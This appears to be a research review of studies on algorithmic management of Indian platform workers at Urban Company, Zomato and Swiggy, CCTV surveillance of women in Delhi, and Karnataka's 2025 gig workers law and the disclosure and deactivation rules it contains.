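In *Designing Domestic Work Platforms*, Sehgal and Yatharth (2022) examined how Urban Company's app controls its workers. They went through the company's customer and worker apps step by step, from sign-up to payment, and then interviewed workers to see how the design affected them. They quote two beauty workers, a home chef and an appliance repairer, but do not say how many people they interviewed.

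Recruits to the app were told that they could be their own boss, but they had little control over their time. Maya, a beauty worker, could choose two-hour slots. If she had a booking at 11, she might finish at 1 and go home to repack her products, which made her too late for another customer at 1.30. Four hours of availability could bring in only one job. Ananya, the chef, had 90-minute slots, which left about 45 minutes for cooking after travel. She said she got the same time even if a family of five wanted both breakfast and lunch.

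Workers could refuse jobs, but several said that three refusals in a week meant no offers for a day, and that more meant none for a week. Beauty workers whose rating fell below 4.6 out of 5 got no jobs until they had retrained without pay, though a customer could easily think 4.5 was a good score.

Maya said she made 50,000–60,000 rupees a month and paid the company 15,000–20,000 for credits, the app's currency for supplies and bookings. She put her remaining income at no less than 40,000 rupees, though 50,000 less 15,000 is only 35,000. Either way, she earned far more than most of the cleaners in the 2019 study. For safety, a male relative went with her to jobs and she stopped work before dark. These precautions limited her hours, and the penalties for refusing jobs made them more expensive.

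Beauty workers had already protested about many of these problems. On 8 October 2021, more than 100 women gathered outside Urban Company's head office in Gurugram, near Delhi. They wanted lower and more stable commissions, control over their hours and a helpline that worked, according to the Centre for Internet and Society. An article on the Centre's website reports that the company threatened to block their accounts and call the police, but later met some of their demands. The article calls the protest "arguably" the first widely reported collective action by women platform workers in India.

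*Labouring (on) the app* (Tandon and Sekharan, 2022) used these protests as a case study. It found that women coped with the app's opaque software by sharing information and looking after one another, and that these networks gave them a common identity as workers, which helped them organise. Training probably helped too. In the domestic work study, most platform workers knew no one else on their platform, but Urban Company workers met at the company's training office. One group suspected that the company gave them different training times to keep them apart, so they ignored the times and attended together.

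The dispute continued after the 2021 concessions. The Third Eye's *New Digital Terrains, New Struggles* describes a protest by 200 workers at the same headquarters in December 2025. Ten months later, Krishnamurthy (2026) interviewed Ganga for *Why gig workers can't choose working hours even in extreme weather*. Ganga, 43, had joined platform work about a decade earlier for its flexible hours. She said she used to choose whether to accept a booking, but the app now assigned bookings automatically. If she cancelled more than four in 28 days, the company would send her for retraining or suspend her access for a few days.

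When heavy rain flooded the roads in May 2026, Ganga asked Urban Company to cancel a job. The help centre replied that it had no weather alert and told her to arrive on time or cancel the booking herself, which would presumably have counted towards her limit. The customer eventually cancelled. Ganga's account suggests that workers have even less choice than in 2022, when they could still turn down a job before it was theirs, but she is only one worker, and the company had not answered Krishnamurthy's questions when the article came out.

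### Cameras and women's safety in Delhi

After a gang rape in Delhi in 2012 led to protests across India, the government promoted CCTV for women's safety. In *Capturing Gender and Class Inequities*, Rathi and Tandon (2019) asked whether the cameras protected women. They interviewed 50 people, including 15 women who used public spaces, 11 police officers, and representatives of residents' associations, shops, the metro and government departments.

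Most of the women supported cameras and wanted more, especially on lonely roads. They expected the cameras to prevent crime or help solve it, and they assumed someone was watching the footage live. The police said nobody watched it constantly and that they had seen the cameras prevent little or no crime, including sexual harassment. An official at the ministry responsible for women's safety funding thought cameras helped investigations but did not make women safer. The police unit for crimes against women and children had no part in running the system.

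Poorer women wanted cameras for a different reason. Many did not trust the police, and some street vendors said officers regularly accused them of thefts they had not committed. They hoped footage would prove their innocence, or make the police believe them when they reported a crime. Others doubted it would help unless an officer was willing to investigate. Some also wanted cameras at the entrances to their slums, which had none, while wealthy housing areas had plenty.

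Rathi and Tandon found that women supported the surveillance system partly because they believed it did things it did not do. The study does not show that cameras fail to reduce crime, because its evidence on this point is the opinion of officials, and Rathi and Tandon did not compare crime in places with and without cameras.

Cameras could also be used against women. The metro used its footage to find missing people, including women who had run away from home. One officer said they turned away husbands who were stalking their wives but helped parents trace runaways. When Rathi and Tandon asked about leaked footage of couples being intimate on metro trains, all but two of the women who answered blamed the couples.

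Private owners controlled most of the cameras. By February 2018 the police had installed about 5,000 and had access to another 175,000 through a partnership scheme. At a meeting in a gated housing area in south Delhi, residents and police discussed domestic workers, drivers and security guards as potential criminals. Middle-class women also wanted cameras to watch outsiders at the gates. The cameras could therefore reassure women residents while putting the women who cleaned their buildings under suspicion.

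Domestic workers also faced surveillance from their families. Rathi and Tandon cite Taskbob, a platform that texted a woman's husband whenever it offered her a job, because husbands were uneasy about not knowing where their wives were. The texts may have allowed some women to take jobs they would otherwise have had to refuse, but they also helped husbands control their wives. Tandon and Rathi's 2024 essay examines MyGate, an app that tracks domestic workers as they enter housing complexes.

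### Online abuse

CIS has done less research on online abuse than on labour. In 2021 it published a report on caste-hate speech on social media, and in 2024 it published one by Sehgal and Nambiar on gender-based abuse on short-video platforms.

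## How does the research bear on management by algorithm and its regulation?

CIS and other researchers have learned from workers how apps reward and punish them, but they have not inspected the software. In July 2024, IFAT and Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Submission of suggestions to the Government of Karnataka*, to which two CIS researchers contributed, proposed changes to the state's draft law on gig workers. The Act that Karnataka passed in 2025 covers more kinds of software than the draft and restricts sudden deactivation. However, it drops the draft's list of what companies would have to tell workers who asked how the software treated them.

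### From job offer to deactivation

Much of the detail comes from two sets of interviews. Sehgal and Yatharth studied Urban Company's apps for CIS in 2022. Sanjay, Chami and colleagues (2025), in *There's no ghost in the machine!*, interviewed 26 workers and five union organisers in late 2024 and early 2025 for IT for Change and the National Law School of India University. Half of the workers were employed in an Amazon warehouse near Delhi. The other 13, all men, were seven food delivery workers, five home service workers and only one ride-hailing driver, so the evidence on taxi drivers is very limited.

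An app first selects which worker to offer a job. In CIS's studies of on-demand platforms, workers could usually accept or decline. According to Sanjay and colleagues, Urban Company changed this in 2023 with a feature called auto-acceptance. Workers who turn it on get jobs without a chance to refuse them. A union organiser said these workers may earn more but find it hard to take breaks, so women with families tend to avoid the feature and earn less. Workers said they could not easily turn it off during the day. If they fell ill, they needed a doctor's note to cancel without a penalty, and the note covered only that day.

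Workers at Urban Company told CIS that refusing or cancelling jobs can reduce later offers. The ride-hailing driver told Sanjay and colleagues that Namma Yatri, an app that charges drivers a flat subscription instead of a commission, showed him fewer rides after he cancelled some. He had waited ten minutes for the customers before cancelling. A food delivery worker said that when he used an option to receive orders on his route home, the app sent him orders far from his house. He felt unable to refuse them because he would lose his bonus, so he worked an extra hour.

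Customers' ratings also affect access to work. CIS documented the penalties for low ratings, and Sanjay and colleagues add that workers saw little reward for high ones. One Urban Company worker, whose rating had never fallen below 4.8 out of 5, said his earnings had not risen. He also said that customers often marked him "not reachable" because the app gave them no better option, and that this counted against him.

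Bonuses keep delivery workers logged in when demand is high. Zomato workers in Bengaluru said they had to be online from noon to 3pm and from 7pm to 10pm to qualify. They also accused the company of diverting orders from workers close to the bonus target to others several kilometres away.

Some platforms make workers book time slots. CIS described how Urban Company's two-hour slots left gaps that workers couldn't fill. On the delivery apps that Sanjay and colleagues studied, how early workers can book depends on their performance. Gold workers can book well ahead, while silver and bronze workers can book only a day before, and slots at busy times fill in under 15 minutes. A worker with a poor score can therefore also lose the best-paid hours. Sanjay and colleagues also cite reporting from 2024 that Swiggy used these tiers to decide who got health insurance.

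CIS documented high commissions and a charge for stolen parcels, both deducted from workers' earnings. Sanjay and colleagues and the Karnataka submission both cite a larger survey, conducted in eight cities by the research group Paigam, in which 68% of workers reported unexplained or arbitrary deductions. Sanjay and colleagues attribute these deductions to algorithms. The longer quotation in the submission shows that the 68% also includes complaints about commission rates and online payments, so the figure does not measure deductions made by algorithms.

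Deactivation is the last step, and CIS found that on-demand companies suspended workers whose ratings were too low. A company can also cut off a worker's access to some kinds of jobs. One Urban Company worker told Sanjay and colleagues that after he complained about his work area, he stopped getting sofa-cleaning jobs, which were better than bathroom cleaning. The company blamed a customer complaint, but he had received no message about one. Another worker missed a job because the notification never reached his phone, and the company said it could not help because he had not accepted the job. Both workers dealt with a person, but having a human manager in the process did not protect them from a bad decision.

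### What workers can and can't see

CIS observed the effects of algorithmic management through workers' descriptions and, at Urban Company, the apps' screens. It did not see the software that matched workers to jobs. Workers can reliably report that the company blocked their accounts or that they got fewer orders, but they usually can't tell whether the cause was a rule in the software, a manager or low demand.

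Zomato has been accused of withholding orders from workers who are close to earning a bonus. A worker who is one order short will notice every order that goes to someone else. The company may have withheld the order to save money, or the software may have picked a worker who was about to pass the restaurant. To find out, a researcher would need the company's dispatch records to compare workers just short of a target with others in the same area at the same time.

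Sanjay and colleagues don't have enough evidence from their interviews to conclude that companies deliberately design the apparent randomness to keep workers anxious. One Bengaluru delivery worker had seen a large screen at a Swiggy office that showed where workers were. He believed managers used it to break up gatherings by sending people orders in opposite directions. This was a guess, which Sanjay and colleagues consider plausible because the company has blocked protesting workers before.

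### The requests to Karnataka

Karnataka published its draft law on 29 June 2024. The Indian Federation of App-based Transport Workers (IFAT) and Vidhi, a legal policy institute, held a meeting about it on 9 July and then sent the labour department a marked-up version. They named 18 contributors from unions, research groups and campaigns, including Chiara Furtado and Nishkala Sekhar of CIS. To explain their changes, they cited Paigam and the International Labour Organization (ILO) rather than CIS's studies.

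The marked-up version mixes the government's wording with the contributors' changes, so existing clauses can look like new requests. A letter of objection, Aggarwal (2024), *The Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill 2024*, quotes many of the draft's original clauses in full. The final text is in the Government of Karnataka's *The Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025* (2025).

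| Contributors' version | Draft of June 2024 | Act of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover partly automated systems | Fully automated decisions only | Automated decisions with or without human intervention | Adopted |
| Tell workers the main parameters for work and pay without being asked | Main parameters for work, on request | Companies explain how to request information | Weaker than the draft |
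| 14 days' notice of material changes to the software | 14 days' notice of changes to the contract | 14 days' notice of changes to the contract | Left out |
| Prevent discrimination by automated systems | Already included | Kept, with disability added | Kept and extended |
| Hear workers in person before termination | Written reasons and 14 days' notice | The same, plus "the principles of natural justice" | Partly adopted |
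| Provide a human contact | Already included | Kept | Kept |
| Apply the law on sexual harassment at work | Not included | Not included | Left out |

Some of the Act's wording is close to the contributors', but other people also commented on the draft, so the similarity does not show whose advice the government followed.

The wider definition removes an easy way for companies to avoid the law. Shobhit S. (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency under Karnataka's Gig Workers' Bill*, pointed out that people usually play some part in AI systems' decisions. Under the draft, a company could have argued that its software was exempt because a manager approved each deactivation. The contributors asked the state to include systems with "no or minimal" human intervention, and the Act goes further.

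The loss of the draft's disclosure list matters more. Under the draft, a delivery worker could have asked how the app allocated and assessed work, why it might deny him work, how it rated him and which category it had put him in. The company would have had to answer in writing, in a language he knew. The contributors wanted companies to send this information to every worker without being asked, and to include pay and the grounds for deactivation. Section 13 of the Act requires the company to tell him how to seek information about the parameters that affect his working conditions, such as fares and customer feedback. The Act does not list what the answer must contain, and leaves the details to rules.

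Karnataka published draft rules in July 2025 that would let workers request this information, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill, 2025*. The same brief describes a stronger 2025 law in Bihar, which requires companies to tell workers what criteria they use to distribute work and how the rating system operates.

The notice clause has a similar gap. If a delivery company started giving ratings more weight when it allocated slots, a worker could lose his best hours without any change to his contract, and the company would not have to warn him. The draft's notice clause covered only contracts, but its list of disputes included failing to tell workers about changes to algorithms, as PRS Legislative Research noted. The Act also drops a promise that workers who rejected new terms could leave without losing their existing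 entitlements.

The draft let workers refuse a set number of jobs each week, with reasonable cause and "without any adverse consequences". The Act requires contracts to state a right to refuse jobs, with no limit on the number and no need for a reason, but it omits the words about consequences. A company could therefore argue that it may lower a worker's acceptance rate when he refuses a job, even though he has the right to refuse.

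The Act's rules on deactivation are potentially strict. It defines termination almost exactly as the contributors did, to include blocking or suspending a worker for any length of time. A company that suspends someone for a day may therefore have to give written reasons and 14 days' notice. It is less clear whether this covers a worker who can still log in but gets no offers, the penalty CIS heard about at Urban Company. "Natural justice" in Indian law normally includes a chance to answer the accusation, though not necessarily in person.

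The Act allows immediate termination in cases of bodily harm. The contributors had proposed a wider exception for threats to life or liberty, with complaints of sexual harassment as an example. Harassment without physical injury may fall outside the Act's exception. Women workers who are themselves harassed also remain unsure of their rights, because the Act omits a requested provision applying India's 2013 law on workplace sexual harassment to them as if they were employees.

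Mukherjee and Bakshi (2024) confirm in *New Hope for Gig Workers?*, their summary for a law firm, that the draft included the ban on discrimination and the provision for a human contact from the start. It is unclear whether the ban covers the religion and caste filters that CIS found on domestic work sites, because the employer chooses to hide all Muslim cooks, for example, but the company built the filter. The Act requires companies to "take measures" against discrimination by their systems, and removing such a filter would be an obvious measure.

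### Objections from the companies

Aggarwal wrote to Karnataka's chief minister on behalf of Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry. He argued that the draft duplicated the national Code on Social Security and treated independent contractors as employees. He also objected to the paperwork, saying companies would struggle to keep the state's register accurate because between 40% and 80% of a platform's active workers can change within six months. He added that a fixed notice period could stop companies from acting quickly against fraud or violence.

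He objected that disclosure could reveal proprietary information, since many workers use several apps and might pass what they learned to a competitor. Pratap reported in *Nasscom and IAMAI raise issues with Karnataka Gig Workers Bill* that the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) objected more broadly, asking the government to "tone down" the clauses on automated systems because they would create unrealistic expectations.

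Shobhit S., who works at a research centre at National Law University Delhi, argued for disclosure because companies' secrecy stops workers from making sensible decisions about whether to take a job or switch platforms. This is a good answer to Nasscom on the main parameters. The draft did not ask for source code or exact formulas, and a competitor would gain little from learning that an app considers distance, ratings and cancellations. Exact formulas would be more sensitive, and workers could use them to game the system.

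Aggarwal's claim that a right to refuse work was redundant is weaker. He said workers could decline jobs or switch off the app. They could, but the workers CIS interviewed at Urban Company described losing a day's offers for declining jobs.

Shobhit S. also criticised the draft for doing too little. A driver can learn from a list of parameters how the system works in general, but not why he lost work on a particular day. Shobhit S. therefore wanted companies to give reasons for individual decisions that harmed workers, and to let workers ask a person to review them. He also wanted protection against retaliation, because workers who had complained reported threats of suspension. Finally, he proposed that workers be able to use these rights jointly or through representatives, as European Union law allows. A union could then compare hundreds of answers and look for patterns that no single worker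 would see. Sanjay and colleagues likewise criticise the final Act because it gives unions no right to request information.

Along with the disclosure list, the state dropped its power to review contract templates and the clause that let workers take disputes to the industrial courts, as the companies had wanted. It kept the 14-day notice periods and the system for tracking payments to workers, although Nasscom had objected to both.

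### Complaints, fines and the welfare fee

The draft would have let state officials inspect companies for compliance, and the marked-up version expressly extended this to their automated systems. The Karnataka Legislative Assembly's *The Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill, 2025* (2025), which became the Act, gives officials no such power. Enforcement will therefore probably depend heavily on workers' complaints.

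Under the bill, a worker with a complaint about pay, deductions or termination goes first to a committee that the company sets up. The committee has 14 days to report to the worker, although another clause gives it 45 days to issue an order. If the worker hears nothing or is unhappy with the result, the complaint goes to the state's welfare board, whose decision is final. Workers and companies have four seats each on the board, alongside officials and two members from civil society. The contributors had asked for three each.

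The fines are small. The draft set a minimum of 5,000 rupees and a maximum of 100,000, plus up to 5,000 a day if the company kept breaking the law. The bill lowered the maximum for a first contravention to 5,000 rupees, allowed up to 100,000 for later ones, and removed the daily fine. The maximum first fine is less than the average delivery worker in CIS's surveys spent on work expenses each month, so it would have little effect on a large company.

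Workers may find the rules on pay easier to use. Companies must use the invoice for each job to give the reason for any deduction. One part of section 15 also requires them to pay workers at least weekly, though another part permits monthly payments.

The Act funds workers' benefits by charging companies a fee of 1–5% of what they pay workers for each job. PRS Legislative Research points out that on ride-hailing apps such as Rapido and Namma Yatri, the passenger pays the driver directly, so the company pays the driver nothing and owes no fee. Uber would owe the fee for taxis but not for auto-rickshaws, where passengers also pay the driver directly.

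### Telangana and the ILO convention

Neighbouring Telangana passed its own Act in 2026. Its 2025 draft resembled Karnataka's law in its treatment of software, requiring companies only to tell workers how to request information. The draft required written reasons for termination but just seven days' notice. It also required workers to register themselves, which Nasscom had wanted in Karnataka. Companies had to tell workers about deductions and give them a contact for enquiries, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Telangana Gig and Platform Workers (Registration, Social Security, and Welfare)*.

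On 12 June 2026 the ILO adopted a convention on platform work. India abstained. The Karnataka submission had cited an ILO background paper for the negotiations, which identified the lack of transparency in automated decisions as an important gap in workers' protection. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, so this one does not oblige India to change its laws unless India ratifies it, which it can still do despite abstaining.

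### The union's own proposals

CIS also published a policy brief by the All India Gig Workers' Union, which criticises a report on platform work by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank. CIS attached a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The union wants the law to recognise gig workers as employees, with a clear test of employment, whereas Karnataka's Act gives them certain rights without settling whether they are employees.

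It also calls for workers to have individual and collective rights to the data that platforms hold about them. They could take verified records of their training and completed work to another company in a standard format. A driver with five years of good work on one app could then show that record to a rival company, and would lose less if the first app blocked him. Karnataka gives each worker an identification number that applies across platforms, but the Act does not require companies to make work records portable.

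The union demands a minimum of 26,000 rupees a month, which the government would use to set minimum hourly earnings. For a 48-hour week, this comes to about 125 rupees an hour, more than double what the median delivery worker took home in CIS's initial findings. It is also higher than CIS's living wage estimate for any of its four cities.
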